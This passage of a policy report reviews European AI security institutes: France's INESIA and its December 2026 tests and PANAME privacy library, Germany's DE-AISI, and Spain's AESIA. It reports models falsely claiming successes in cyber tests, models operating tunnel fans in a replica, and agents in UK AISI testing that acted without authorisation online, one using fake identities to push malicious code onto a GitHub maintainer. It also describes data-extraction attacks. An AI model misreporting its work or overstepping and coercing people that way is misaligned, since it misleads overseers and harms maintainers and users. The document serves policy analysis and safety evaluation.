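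Access to secrets may matter even more, especially for tests that concern biological or chemical weapons. None of the four members specialises in such weapons, but the SGDSN, which steers the institute, can bring in people from elsewhere in the state. ANSSI reports that national security experts worked with the AI specialists on the tests INESIA presented in December. The AI Office has no comparable arrangement and would find this kind of access hard to buy.

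### Divided responsibility, little dedicated money, low visibility

The critics' first complaint is about who is in charge. The Cour des comptes found that the governance of French AI policy had remained complex, despite some improvements and several examples of good coordination. In a later report, the Sénat called French public regulation of AI "particularly complex". INESIA fits this description because two departments oversee its four members. The Cour des comptes wants a general secretariat for AI to direct the policy as a whole. The secretariat could settle disputes between the SGDSN and the DGE, or become a third body with a say in INESIA's programme.

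The auditors mentioned INESIA only briefly, listing it among the initiatives that the state still had to put into practice. They did most of their fieldwork between March and May 2025, when the institute was only a few months old, and held their last hearings that September. Their remark shows that the state launched INESIA before most of its substance was in place, but it is weak evidence about whether a federation can work.

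Parliament has also raised the question of money, mostly in broader terms than INESIA's budget. Valentin's written question to the minister for AI, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, contrasted the government's large announcements, including the €109 billion figure, with the auditors' findings. The €109 billion is essentially private investment in data centres and computing, so it should not be blamed for INESIA's budget or taken as a sign that France is spending heavily on testing.

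The government has answered critics of the strategy by stressing trust and France's international role. Trust was also the prime minister's argument for INESIA in 2025. In a poll that the auditors cite, 64% of French responses to AI were negative, compared with 54% in Germany and 50% in Italy. INESIA's existence alone is unlikely to change this, because few people have heard of it. The SGDSN hosts INESIA's reports on its own website, and individual members often get the credit, as ANSSI did for PANAME.

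In December 2026, after the auditors' report, INESIA presented test results in four areas, so the government can now answer the auditors with more than a promise. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described France as far behind the United States and China in building models but trying to gain influence through AI security, with INESIA as the main example. Reaching this point took 22 months, which is slow compared with the pace of model development but not by the standards of French administration.

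### What a separate authority would have changed

Institut Montaigne's proposal would have given France a single organisation with a name, a director and a clear line of responsibility. Developers would have known whom to contact, and Parliament could have examined its budget and asked its director why a test was late. Today, a member of parliament who wants to know what INESIA costs has to work it out from the accounts of four bodies and two departments.

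Making INESIA an independent administrative authority, the usual form for bodies such as CNIL, would have required an act of parliament, which was unlikely to pass in January 2025. An independent authority might also have worked less closely with the intelligence and defence services, whose knowledge is the best argument for testing at national level. If it had enforcement powers, developers would have had more reason to be careful about what they showed it voluntarily.

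France could get most of the benefits of an authority without founding one. It could publish a budget line for INESIA, appoint a director whom both departments accept, and assign a fixed number of specialists to the institute for several years at a time. The British example suggests that these steps matter more than legal form. They would also make it possible to measure how much testing capacity INESIA adds in Europe. At present, nobody outside the French government can tell which work the institute made possible and which work its members would have done anyway.

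## What INESIA tested and published in December 2026

At its scientific day on 7 December 2026, INESIA presented tests in four areas: cybersecurity, AI agents, chemical and biological knowledge, and information manipulation. The cybersecurity work is the best documented. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on it and, on the same day, released PANAME with CNIL, the free software that checks whether a model has memorised personal data. ANSSI's account of the day describes each area in one sentence, without model names, scores or numbers of attempts, so readers can tell what INESIA wanted to find out but not how hard the tests were.

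### Taking over a tunnel's fans

In one test, AI models took control of the fans in a replica of a road tunnel, Boero (2026) reports in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*. In a fire, such fans move smoke away from people, but the wrong setting can send it towards them. In 1999, 39 people died when smoke filled the Mont Blanc tunnel between France and Italy. In a modern tunnel, an industrial computer normally reads sensors for smoke and exhaust gases, switches the fans and reports to operators in a control room.

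Systems like this need different tests from office networks. An attack on an office network usually succeeds when the intruder can read or copy data, whereas an attack on a tunnel succeeds when a fan stops, starts or reverses. The equipment often stays in service for decades, and there is far less public writing about it than about ordinary computers, so a model has had less to learn from. Tests have to use a replica because nobody can try such an attack on a tunnel in use, and how much the results show depends on how realistic the replica is.

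Claude Mythos Preview never reached the machinery in the UK AI Security Institute's industrial simulation, so that test left open whether a model could operate it. The models INESIA tested did operate machinery, but how much this adds depends on where they started. If the testers connected them to the control network at the outset, they showed they could work out how an unfamiliar installation operates and change its behaviour. If they first had to break in through an office network, they completed the kind of attack that Mythos Preview could not, which would be considerably more serious. Neither result would show that a model could do the same in a working tunnel, where operators watch the fans and can usually switch to manual control.

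Even the milder reading is useful to the French government. Some operators of tunnels, locks or pumping stations may have assumed that attackers would need rare specialist knowledge of control equipment, and they should now be less sure of that. ANSSI says the work informs its security recommendations, which give it a direct way to tell them.

### Flaws in the Linux kernel

Boero's other main example is the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and, in modified form, Android phones. The kernel controls which parts of the computer's memory each program can use. A flaw in it can let an intruder with limited access take over the whole machine, so both attackers and defenders look for such flaws.

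The kernel's code is public, and so are the records of old flaws and their repairs. This makes the kernel convenient to test with, but many of those records are probably in the models' training data. A model that "finds" a flaw from 2023 may only be reproducing a record of it. Testers can instead use flaws that became public after the model's training ended, or ask the model to find new ones. New flaws have no existing record to check the model's answers against, so a specialist has to check every one. France has such specialists at ANSSI, though their time is scarce.

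False alarms also complicate the scoring. If a model reports 50 flaws and only five are real, the list may still be very useful to an attacker who can try them all quickly, because a single real flaw can be enough. The volunteers and companies that maintain the kernel have to examine all 50 and spend nine-tenths of their effort on false alarms. A single accuracy figure of 10% would make the model look poor to both groups, although it is much more useful to the attacker.

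ANSSI's starting point is partly defensive. It observes that advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematical problems and carry out complex technical tasks, which could help defenders find vulnerabilities quickly. The mathematical reasoning may explain the forged signature that Boero also mentions. This was presumably a digital signature, a number attached to a file that only the holder of a secret key should be able to compute. Computers use such signatures to check, for example, whether a software update is genuine. Test designers often weaken a signature scheme on purpose to create a solvable puzzle, and a model that solves one has not broken the schemes in everyday use.

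Marchive (2026), in *IA et sécurité*, draws the more general conclusion from INESIA's analysis that frontier models speed up automated attacks. Faster attacks can do harm even if they use no new methods. An organisation that takes two weeks to install a patch is fairly safe if attackers need a month to exploit the flaw, but exposed if they need two days.

### Successes that had not happened

According to Boero, the models' own reports also included false claims of success. A tester who relied on those reports would have overestimated the models.

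Claims about the tunnel are easy to check because a fan either changed speed or did not. Claims about kernel flaws are harder to check because a model can confidently describe a flaw, locate it in the code and explain its consequences, and be wrong about all of it. A careful tester counts a flaw only when it can be reproduced on a test machine. The French testers noticed the false claims, which is modest evidence of competence, since somebody must have compared the models' reports with what had happened.

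The false claims are not very reassuring, because an attacker can also check results, discard the false ones and use the rest. The claims would hinder an attacker most when the target is out of sight. Someone attacking a tunnel from another country, for example, sees only what the control system reports and may not know whether the fans actually stopped.

False claims may cause more trouble for ordinary users. A company might ask an AI agent to repair a weakness in its network and be told the job is done. If the agent didn't make the repair, the company is worse off than before, because it has stopped looking for the problem. Anyone who gives agents such work needs to check the result separately, and INESIA's tests could provide examples to support this advice.

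### Agents, dangerous knowledge and public debate

ANSSI uses the same sentence to describe the work on agents and the work on cybersecurity, saying that both measure how far AI models can contribute to an attack on an information system. This may be an editing mistake, but the two subjects do overlap, because a model that attacks a network in many steps, using tools and reacting to what it finds, is acting as an agent. ANSSI also says the results inform recommendations on deploying agents, which suggests a second concern about the agents that organisations install themselves. An assistant that can read a company's email and open its files is a new weak point, even if nobody ever uses it to attack anyone else.

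As part of its work on dangerous substances, INESIA measured the sensitive knowledge that models provide in biology and chemistry. The work appears under the French abbreviation for nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical and explosive risks, but its stated aim is narrower and apparently did not include nuclear or radiological weapons.

Measuring what information a model provides is easier than measuring what a person could do with it. Some of that information may be in any university library, so the specialists who judge the answers have to know what is hard to find as well as what is correct. Their answer key is itself sensitive. A fuller test would compare how well people do with and without the model's help, but that takes many volunteers and a lot of time, and ANSSI mentions no such comparison.

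Refusals also hide the information a closed model could provide, unless the developer supplies a version without safeguards. If anyone can download a model, testers can try to remove its safeguards themselves, so a national institute can investigate it properly without asking the developer's permission.

The fourth area was information manipulation. INESIA measured what stance models take on narratives in public debate. One way to do this is to put the same claim to a model in several wordings and languages and record whether it endorses the claim, rejects it or presents it as disputed. This could show whether the model answers differently in French and Russian, or changes its answer once the user hints at a political opinion.

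ANSSI connects this work to detecting and characterising information manipulation from abroad, but the connection is loose. A model may repeat a foreign government's story because the story was common in its training data, without anyone having planned it. Measuring the model's stance helps with that problem, but it reveals little about foreign campaigns, which can use an even-handed model to write thousands of posts.

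This is also the most politically delicate of the four areas, because someone in a government body has to choose the narratives. Critics would rightly object if the list included ordinary opposition to government policy. INESIA could answer much of that objection by publishing the list and the scoring rules, but developers could then train their models to do well on those questions. Having an independent panel review the list in confidence might be a reasonable compromise.

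### PANAME and the memory of models

PANAME addresses a different problem, the extraction of personal data from AI models, on which European law is already fairly specific. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted an opinion on AI models in December 2024. It concluded that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies in many cases to models trained on personal data, because models can memorise that data. A developer who wants to treat a model as anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, very often has to show that it resists attempts to extract the data.

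Researchers had studied such attempts for about ten years, but mostly with experimental code written for scientific papers. Smaller companies found this code hard to use. According to CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), the four partners therefore planned a common library and divided the work. PEReN would do most of the programming, ANSSI would contribute its knowledge of attacks, and CNIL would steer the project and provide the legal framework. Inria, through the privacy research project IPoP, was responsible for the scientific side.

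CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), the call for organisations to try the software, uses faces to explain the idea behind the tests. A model that generalises learns what human faces have in common and can recognise new ones. A model that is too complex for its data, or is trained on it for too long, starts to memorise particular faces. When it is given one of those faces again, it responds with extreme confidence and almost no error, and the tests look for this difference in behaviour.

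The most basic test is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. One way to test a language model is to measure its loss on a text. The model assigns a probability to each word based on the words before it, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. If the model gives every word a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At 0.2, it is about 1.6. A very low loss on a private letter suggests that the letter was in the training data.

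A low loss does not prove that a model was trained on a record, because almost any model can predict some texts well, such as common proverbs. Testers can account for this by training "shadow models", which are similar to the model under test, some with the record in their training data and some without it. They then compare the tested model's loss on the record with the losses of both groups. This works well for small models, but few organisations could afford to train even one shadow model of a frontier model. On its form, CNIL asked applicants whether they could supply shadow models and, if not, whether computing power was the main obstacle.

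PANAME also covers data reconstruction, in which an attacker tries to rebuild a record from the model, and attribute inference, in which an attacker has part of a record and tries to fill in the rest. For example, someone who knows a patient's age, town and profession might use a hospital's model to infer the patient's illness.

An audit with PANAME has five steps, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The user connects the software to a model, sets up the data, runs the attacks, calculates measures of risk and produces a report. The measures need careful interpretation, because a low overall success rate can hide a serious leak affecting a few people. Suppose a membership test covers 1,000 records, half of them from the training data, and gets 520 right, when pure guessing would get about 500. The attack could have produced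 that total by guessing on 960 people and determining with certainty whether the other 40 were in the training data.

The audit can count as processing personal data, since a successful attack reveals someone's details. CNIL suggested that participants in the trial could treat the audit as scientific research. They had to use safeguards, such as a secure environment and restricted access, and could not base decisions about any individual on the results. About thirty companies volunteered to try the software without pay before its release.

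The publishers warn that a negative result cannot rule out a leak. An attack outside the library may succeed where those in it fail, and past attacks have used unexpected methods. Lausson recalls that people could once get ChatGPT to reveal training data by making it repeat the word "poem". A company that runs PANAME and finds nothing has useful evidence for its file, but must still make the rest of the case that its model is anonymous.

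The software is also more useful to a developer than to an outsider. An outside tester can connect it to a commercial model over the internet but normally sees only the outputs, while several of the stronger attacks need the model's internal values. Membership tests work best with records known to come from the training data, which large developers rarely publish. To audit a closed frontier model, an authority would still need the developer's help or a legal power to demand it.

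PANAME is probably the most directly useful of the 7 December releases for Europe as a whole, because the GDPR is the same law in all member states and other data protection authorities can use PANAME's open code without adopting French policy. The publishers plan a scientific challenge soon and a practical workshop in early 2027. If other authorities take part, PANAME could lead to a shared European method.

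### How much capacity the work demonstrates

PANAME is weak evidence about INESIA itself. CNIL, which led the project, is not a member of the institute, and the partners described PANAME as their own collaboration when they started it in June 2025. They planned 18 months for it and released the first version on time. That is to the credit of the French bodies involved, but they might have done the same without INESIA. LNE, the member with the longest record of testing AI, was not a publisher of PANAME or the cybersecurity report. It may have worked on the other areas, but the published work doesn't yet show what a federation that includes a measurement laboratory can do that ANSSI, Inria and PEReN could not do by themselves.

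The cybersecurity tests are better evidence because they needed people who understood tunnel equipment, others who could run the models properly, and a third group to verify the results. Some of the findings confirm earlier work by developers and the UK institute, which had already shown that models can find software flaws and carry out long attacks. Confirmation by a French body has some value for a government that does not want to rely on a company's account of its own product, but it adds less to what Europe knows than the tunnel test does. The work on public debate is also distinctive, since testers in London or San Francisco would be less likely to know which French narratives to ask about.

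The age of the models makes the reported failures less reliable than the successes. Designing and running such tests, then checking and clearing the results for publication, takes time, so even a team that starts with the newest models will often report on ones that already have successors. The successors of a model that could operate the fans very probably can too, but a newer model may find a kernel flaw that an older one missed, possibly within months. Operators should therefore take the successes in the French report seriously and avoid relying on the failures. ANSSI (2026) had called for regular reassessment in an earlier overview of the threat from generative AI, because attackers and organisations were changing how they used the technology so quickly.

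ANSSI mentions no test of an unreleased model and no agreement with a developer. Confidentiality could explain this, but an institute with pre-deployment access would have had good reason to mention it, at least in general terms, at an event meant to show its work. The December presentation therefore gives no evidence that INESIA could warn a developer or the government before a model was released.

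Outsiders can check some of the work more easily than the rest. Anyone can run PANAME and read its code. The kernel is public, so other laboratories could repeat the kernel tests if they knew the model versions, the instructions and the number of attempts. The tunnel test would require access to the replica or a detailed description of it, which might also help an attacker. Governments are unlikely to publish the questions and answers on chemistry and biology, so the best available check would be for another government's specialists to repeat the test in confidence.

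INESIA's priorities for 2027 address some of these weaknesses. Better evaluation methods could make its results easier to compare with those of other institutes. INESIA describes the skills it plans to develop in adversarial methods as "sovereign", which suggests that France does not want to depend on developers or foreign institutes for them. Following up the diagnosis of incidents would add evidence from real use, which no replica can provide. None of the five priorities mentions earlier access to models. INESIA can improve its methods with its own staff, but it would have to persuade developers to grant that access.

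## Germany's DE-AISI

Germany started later than France and has decided less about its institute's structure. DE-AISI began inside two existing agencies, much as INESIA began with four, and the government has announced a second phase in which the institute will grow. It could then remain a joint project of the two agencies or become a separate organisation with its own staff and money, an option France did not take in 2025.

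### From lobbying to a "virtual" institute

Proposals for a national AI institute had circulated in Berlin for more than a year before the government acted. In March 2025 KIRA, a non-profit centre that studies AI risks, proposed an independent scientific institute without regulatory powers, according to the Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's public register of lobbying. The KI Bundesverband, an association of AI companies, wanted a national institute to prepare Germany for cyberattacks that use AI, according to the Lobbyregister's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026). Claude Mythos's hacking capabilities then made the matter urgent.

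The National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs and his coalition created in 2025 to respond to crises, approved the institute on 8 June 2026. At the same meeting, the council discussed the Middle East and decided to review the laws on supplying the population and the armed forces in a crisis, according to dpa's *Germany to set up AI safety institute* (2026). The council therefore treated advanced AI as a security matter from the start, whereas France announced INESIA just before a summit that was also meant to attract investment.

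The institute's tasks are to analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models and to work with similar bodies abroad, including on common standards. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity agency, previously did such work and took part in an international meeting on AI safety standards in Seoul in December 2025.

The interior ministry and the ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation jointly lead the institute. They started it as a "virtual" organisation, drawing on people and resources at the BSI and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) instead of having its own. According to Pralle and colleagues, a spokesperson for the digital ministry said in early August that this "nucleus" was already at work. The institute formally launched in Berlin on 31 August, without a photo call or a ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut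 geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

The BSI covers security and the BNetzA covers safety. In Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* (2026), security means protecting AI systems against attack and manipulation, while safety concerns risks from the systems themselves, such as errors and unexpected behaviour. The two overlap in frontier models. If an agent breaks into a network, that is a security problem when a criminal told it to and a safety problem when it misunderstood its task, but testers would measure its ability to break in the same way in both cases.

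The BNetzA is a less obvious choice for this work than the BSI. It regulates networks such as electricity and telecommunications, and its work on AI is mostly supervision. Under the AI Act, it coordinates the national authorities and acts as the federal market surveillance authority for product sectors that had no regulator before (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Established authorities keep their own fields, such as BaFin in finance. In this role, the BNetzA can learn a lot about how companies use AI, but it has had little reason so far to employ people who can measure whether a model would evade human control.

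### What the government has settled

DE-AISI will not regulate. The BSI has stated that the institute is not designed for regulatory or market surveillance work, and Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) describes it as a "think and do tank". Developers may still worry about the BNetzA's role in enforcing the AI Act.

The government has also chosen Berlin for the first phase. Pralle and colleagues think this was right, because the institute will mainly advise ministries, often at short notice and sometimes with classified material. They compare the institute to the Federal Intelligence Service, which moved its headquarters from Pullach in Bavaria to Berlin for similar reasons. Berlin also has a large AI industry and may be easier to recruit for than the alternatives.

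The institute's location in its second phase is undecided. The Saarland wants it in Saarbrücken, home to CISPA, a research centre for information security, and to the headquarters of several other institutes with expertise in computer science. The state has offered to pay the rent for a time. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, for Dresden and Darmstadt. These bids fit Germany's long practice of spreading federal institutions around the country. But the uncertainty could hurt recruitment, because a specialist who moves a family to Berlin in 2027 will want to know whether the job might move to Saarbrücken a year or two later.

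### How wide the remit should be

The government has not said exactly what DE-AISI will study. The National Security Council seems to have had mainly cybersecurity in mind, but the nucleus also covers safety, including the risk that people lose control of powerful systems. The digital ministry has announced a wider range of subjects for the second phase, and the institute is also to assess the opportunities of advanced AI and share security findings with companies and civil society.

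Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper by Germany's main digital industry association, proposes limiting the institute's remit to offensive cyber capabilities, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Bitkom wants to leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies that already deal with them. Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026) reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) disagree and want the remit to include privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in hiring, healthcare, public services and policing.

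The narrow remit is better for at least the first few years. The DFKI researchers have a point, since far more Germans will encounter AI in a job application than in a cyberattack. But other authorities are already responsible for these subjects, while very few public bodies in Germany can test a frontier model, and a small institute that took on both kinds of work would probably do neither well.

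Bitkom's position also suits its members, which by its own account include nearly all the global technology companies, because a research-only institute is more comfortable for them than another regulator. But the argument for such an institute does not depend on their interests. KIRA proposed a non-regulatory institute more than a year before Bitkom's paper, and Pralle and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

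The planned work on opportunities is harder to defend. A government needs advice on how to use AI, but if the same institute both promotes adoption and reports on dangers, outsiders may wonder whether it softened a warning about a product to encourage its use. Bitkom itself wants other parts of government to handle competitiveness and data centres.

### No long-term plan, and no clear line in the draft budget

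On 27 October 2026, the German government told parliament that it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, and would build it up step by step, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). It had given a similar answer about the institute's legal form in July.

The cabinet adopted its draft of the 2027 federal budget in July, before DE-AISI's launch. In its analysis, *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026), the association Bitkom could not tell whether the draft contained any money for DE-AISI or under which heading. Parliament can change the draft, but the government's answer in October gave no sign that the government had asked for a large sum.

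The institute could still receive money through the BSI. The draft raises the BSI's spending on specialist tasks by €58.4 million, to €153.7 million, and its spending on computer equipment and software by €50.6 million, to €93.9 million. Together, the increases total €109 million, more than anyone has proposed spending on DE-AISI in a year. But the BSI has many other new duties, and Bitkom notes that the budget does not detail how the agency will divide the extra money.

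Funding through the BSI would be enough for a first phase, but it would make DE-AISI hard to examine from outside, as INESIA already is. The institute's director would have to negotiate with the BSI's management for every staff position. It would also remain unclear how the BNetzA's half of the work would be funded, since the BSI's budget does not cover testers at another agency.

### The British benchmark

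Almost everyone in the German debate compares the plans with the UK's AI Security Institute. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, the UK institute is known internationally for testing new models before release, including Anthropic's Mythos series and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It has £66 million a year (a little over €76 million) and more than 250 employees, according to Bitkom. It also has priority access to the British government's computing resources.

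Money only partly explains the institute's success. Bitkom points to its early recruitment. Within eleven weeks it had assembled a team that included respected researchers and people from leading AI companies. The prime minister of the day had personally helped to recruit the first of them, and good researchers then attracted others. They published at the main AI conferences and in the journal *Science*. Bitkom argues that this scientific standing is one reason developers voluntarily show the institute unreleased models, since they learn from the tests too.

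Proposals for a German institute's annual funding range from €60 million to at least €75 million, according to Pralle and colleagues. The higher proposal is from Bitkom, which wants at least €100 million in total over the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. If the institute spent as much per employee as the British one, €60 million would pay for almost 200 people and €75 million for almost 250. Either would be a large addition to European testing, given that the AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people when enforcement began.

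These comparisons probably make the German proposals look better funded than they are. The UK institute has priority access to public computers, so it may not have to pay the full market price for long tests. A German institute with the same budget and no such priority would have less left for salaries. Germany also has large public research computers, and a guaranteed share of one might be worth several million euros to DE-AISI.

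Bitkom proposes releasing the money in stages, and only as the institute hires people with a strong technical and scientific reputation. This condition would keep the institute from having a large budget but few capable testers. It could also be circular, because a leading researcher with other offers will hesitate to join an organisation whose budget depends on whether others join. To address this, Bitkom suggests first recruiting a technical director of international standing, who would then build the founding team. This could work if the director has a firm promise of money from the outset.

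A smaller start would also be reasonable. Twenty good testers who focus on attacks on German power grids or hospitals could give the government more information than 200 people who repeat tests the British have already done. The case for €75 million is strongest if Germany wants to test every important new model across several subjects. If it mainly wants to understand its own weaknesses, much less money may be enough for a few years.

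### The case for a state-owned company

Pralle and colleagues think the government should consider making DE-AISI a GmbH, the usual German form of limited company, mainly because of pay. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants world-class experts, but ordinary German public-sector salaries may not be enough to attract them. The payroll company Rise found that pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment had risen by 45% since 2023.

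The federal government would own the whole company. German lawyers call this formal privatisation, because the task stays with the state and only the organisation that performs it changes. The company would be modelled on SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, which funds risky inventions and is also a GmbH wholly owned by the federal government. Since 2023, the SPRIND Act has given it several freedoms that an ordinary federal body lacks.

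Public-sector collective agreements would not bind a company in the same way as they bind a federal authority, but the *Besserstellungsverbot* would still apply. This rule forbids bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Most bodies need someone else's permission for an exception. Section 5 of the SPRIND Act lets SPRIND make its own exceptions for compelling reasons, because parliament accepted that contract negotiations in competitive fields have to move quickly. Bitkom wants a similar exception for DE-AISI.

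The second freedom is to keep money left over at the end of the year. Under normal budget rules, an agency usually loses whatever it has not spent by December, which encourages hasty spending and makes it difficult to save for something unexpected. Section 15(2) of the Federal Budget Code allows an exception called self-administration, which lets a body carry money into later years and move it between projects within the approved purposes. SPRIND may do this with 30% of its annual federal allocation.

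For a budget of €75 million, the same share would be €22.5 million. If DE-AISI planned expensive tests for October and the developer postponed the model until February, the institute could keep the money for those tests instead of losing it or buying equipment it did not need. Developers change their release dates often enough to make this useful.

Pralle and colleagues write that if DE-AISI were a company, the government would control it as sole shareholder. The government would appoint the executive director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information. The articles of association could set more specific requirements, and limited liability would in principle cap the risk to the federal budget.

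These powers would keep the company accountable to the government but do less to protect its scientific independence. A minister who can give instructions could ask the director to delay an awkward report. The articles could rule this out by allowing instructions on the budget and general priorities but not on test results or whether to publish them. Parliament would also need regular reports directly from the institute, or it would learn about the institute only through the ministry that controls it.

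Making DE-AISI a GmbH would not guarantee any of these advantages. Without its own law, the company would still be subject to the *Besserstellungsverbot*, and its money might still lapse at the end of the year. Bitkom proposes that the cabinet found the company quickly and that parliament then pass a law on pay and, later, on access to classified material. The company might therefore exist for some time before it could pay the salaries that the government created it to offer.

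### What ordinary public law could achieve

Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a body under public law could have similar freedoms, but part of the answer follows from their own examples. Self-administration comes from the general budget code and does not depend on a body being a company. The state has already extended it to research institutions outside universities, and parliament could grant it to a federal institute in the annual budget.

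Pay is harder to fix, but parliament can change the rules here too, and could allow the institute a limited number of contracts above the normal scales. The UK institute is part of a government department and still pays better than the rest of the civil service, so a public body can do this if its government wants it to. The German interior ministry might worry that other agencies would demand the same, and the exception would be easier to limit if the institute were a separate company.

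A public body would be better placed to handle classified material. The BSI already does so, while Bitkom expects that a company could do so only in the medium term and would first need a legal basis. For tests involving chemical or biological weapons, a delay of a year or two would matter more than a somewhat higher salary. The government could reduce this problem by leaving such tests with security-cleared staff at the BSI while the company developed its other work.

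A new independent federal authority and a company (GmbH) with SPRIND's freedoms would both need an act of parliament, so neither route is much quicker. The GmbH is probably the better choice if the government wants an institute as large as Britain's. If it intends to spend €10 million or €20 million a year, a unit at the BSI with a few well-paid posts and funds that carry over from year to year could provide most of what it needs. It would make sense to decide on the size before the legal form, but the government has so far decided on neither.

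### What went wrong elsewhere

Germany could avoid mistakes that other countries have made. Testers often give a model tools, an open internet connection and weaker safeguards, so a test can affect real systems. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the worst case, Wählisch reports, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It created several fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code.

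The institute's own staff identified and disclosed the behaviour. They acknowledged that they had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it, and the institute set out to change its testing practices. Anyone who tests agents on the live internet needs to watch them continuously, restrict what they can do and be able to disconnect them at once. DE-AISI should have these controls, and an independent procedure for reviewing serious incidents, before its first such test.

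Wählisch also warns that an institute can find a danger and be unable to act on it. Because it relies on companies for access, it also has a reason to soften its criticism of their models. A company can mention in its own report that a government tested the model, without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought its response was adequate. DE-AISI could limit this by agreeing with each developer in advance that the institute may publish at least a short summary whenever the developer advertises the test.

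A change of government can redirect an AI testing body. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security, innovation and competitiveness. An elected government may change such a body's priorities, but it should not be able to alter its findings. Wählisch recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient results. Of these, the German government has been slowest to provide stable funding.

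He would judge DE-AISI by what others do with its work, for example whether a company changed a model, an authority prevented an incident or a grid operator improved its defences. This is better than counting reports, but it is hard on a new institute, because a ministry can ignore an excellent warning and prevented attacks are hard to count. Whether other institutes can reproduce its results would be a fairer test in its first years.

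### Germany and France compared

France is ahead in staff, mainly because INESIA can draw on researchers at Inria and the measurement laboratory LNE. Germany has comparable organisations, such as DFKI, CISPA and its national metrology institute, but they are not part of the first phase. Neither country has published how many people work on its institute's tests. Most of these people already worked for the state, so both institutes have so far reorganised European testing capacity more than they have increased it. Germany could change this in its second phase by creating new posts.

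Neither body is publicly known to have a share of a supercomputer. Without one, both would be limited in running long tests of models that anyone can download.

DE-AISI is officially meant to stay out of applying regulation, while INESIA's tasks include helping to apply it. Germany has therefore made the clearer promise to developers whose models it wants to test. But no resulting agreement with a developer is publicly known, and Pralle and colleagues expect early access to models to be difficult in any case, since even the UK institute has reportedly had trouble obtaining it.

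The BSI knows cyber threats as well as ANSSI does, because both agencies defend government networks and see real attacks. Neither the BSI nor the BNetzA is an obvious specialist in chemical and biological weapons, so Germany would have to bring in experts from elsewhere in the state, as France can through the SGDSN. The National Security Council would be a natural place to arrange this, because the ministries that know most about such weapons already sit on it.

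France also has results to show, unlike Germany so far. Neither Invest in Berlin's report on the launch nor the longer account by Pralle and colleagues mentions a completed test, a director or a new hire at DE-AISI. This is understandable for an institute only a few months old. INESIA presented tests in four areas 22 months after it was announced, and at the same pace Germany would present its own in spring 2028.

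## Spain, Italy, the Netherlands and other member states

The AI Act requires every member state to appoint market surveillance authorities but does not require any of them to test frontier models. A country can therefore have an AI agency that imposes large fines but has no staff who could run a simulated attack on a company network. Spain, Italy and the Netherlands have put most of their effort into supervision under the Act. The Dutch government is also considering an institute like the UK's.

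The Digital Omnibus gave these regulators even less reason to learn how to test frontier models, because under the Act they now rarely deal with the companies that make them.

### Spain's AESIA

A Spanish law on start-ups provided for the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), and a royal decree approved its statute in August 2023, according to the agency. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act at the time. AESIA is based in A Coruña and belongs to the ministry for digital transformation. It has its own legal personality, assets and management autonomy, according to Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026). INESIA appears to have no legal personality, so it would be easier for AESIA to sign a confidentiality agreement with a developer.

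AESIA does different work, though. Its *Información Institucional* lists supervision, advice, awareness-raising and training, all intended to reduce risks to safety, privacy, health, equal treatment and fundamental rights. Since August 2025 the agency has been able to impose fines of up to €35 million, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026). The Act reserves fines of that size for banned practices, such as AI that manipulates people into harming themselves. AESIA cannot use them to force a provider to open a frontier model for testing, because only the AI Office supervises models.

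AESIA's statute (BOE, 2023) creates a subdirectorate for reports and test infrastructure. In a June 2024 presentation, AESIA (2024) listed an evaluation of ALIA among its next steps, as a way to develop good practice. ALIA is a family of language models funded by the Spanish state, so AESIA can practise on it without negotiating with a foreign company for access. But ALIA is well behind the frontier, and evaluating it would provide little evidence of what a model like Claude Mythos can do. No results of the ALIA evaluation are publicly known, and there is no public evidence that AESIA has tested a frontier model.

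The agency has also been slow to hire. In 2024 it wanted to reach a critical mass of staff quickly, but it opened a competition for permanent posts only on 25 March 2025. Eleven months later, the selection board was still proposing applicants to exclude, according to AESIA's *Relación de personas aspirantes propuestos para excluir del proceso selectivo* (2026). The agency's *Resolución de la Dirección* (2026), on the award of permanent posts, is dated 1 July 2026. It is not publicly known how many of its staff could test a model.

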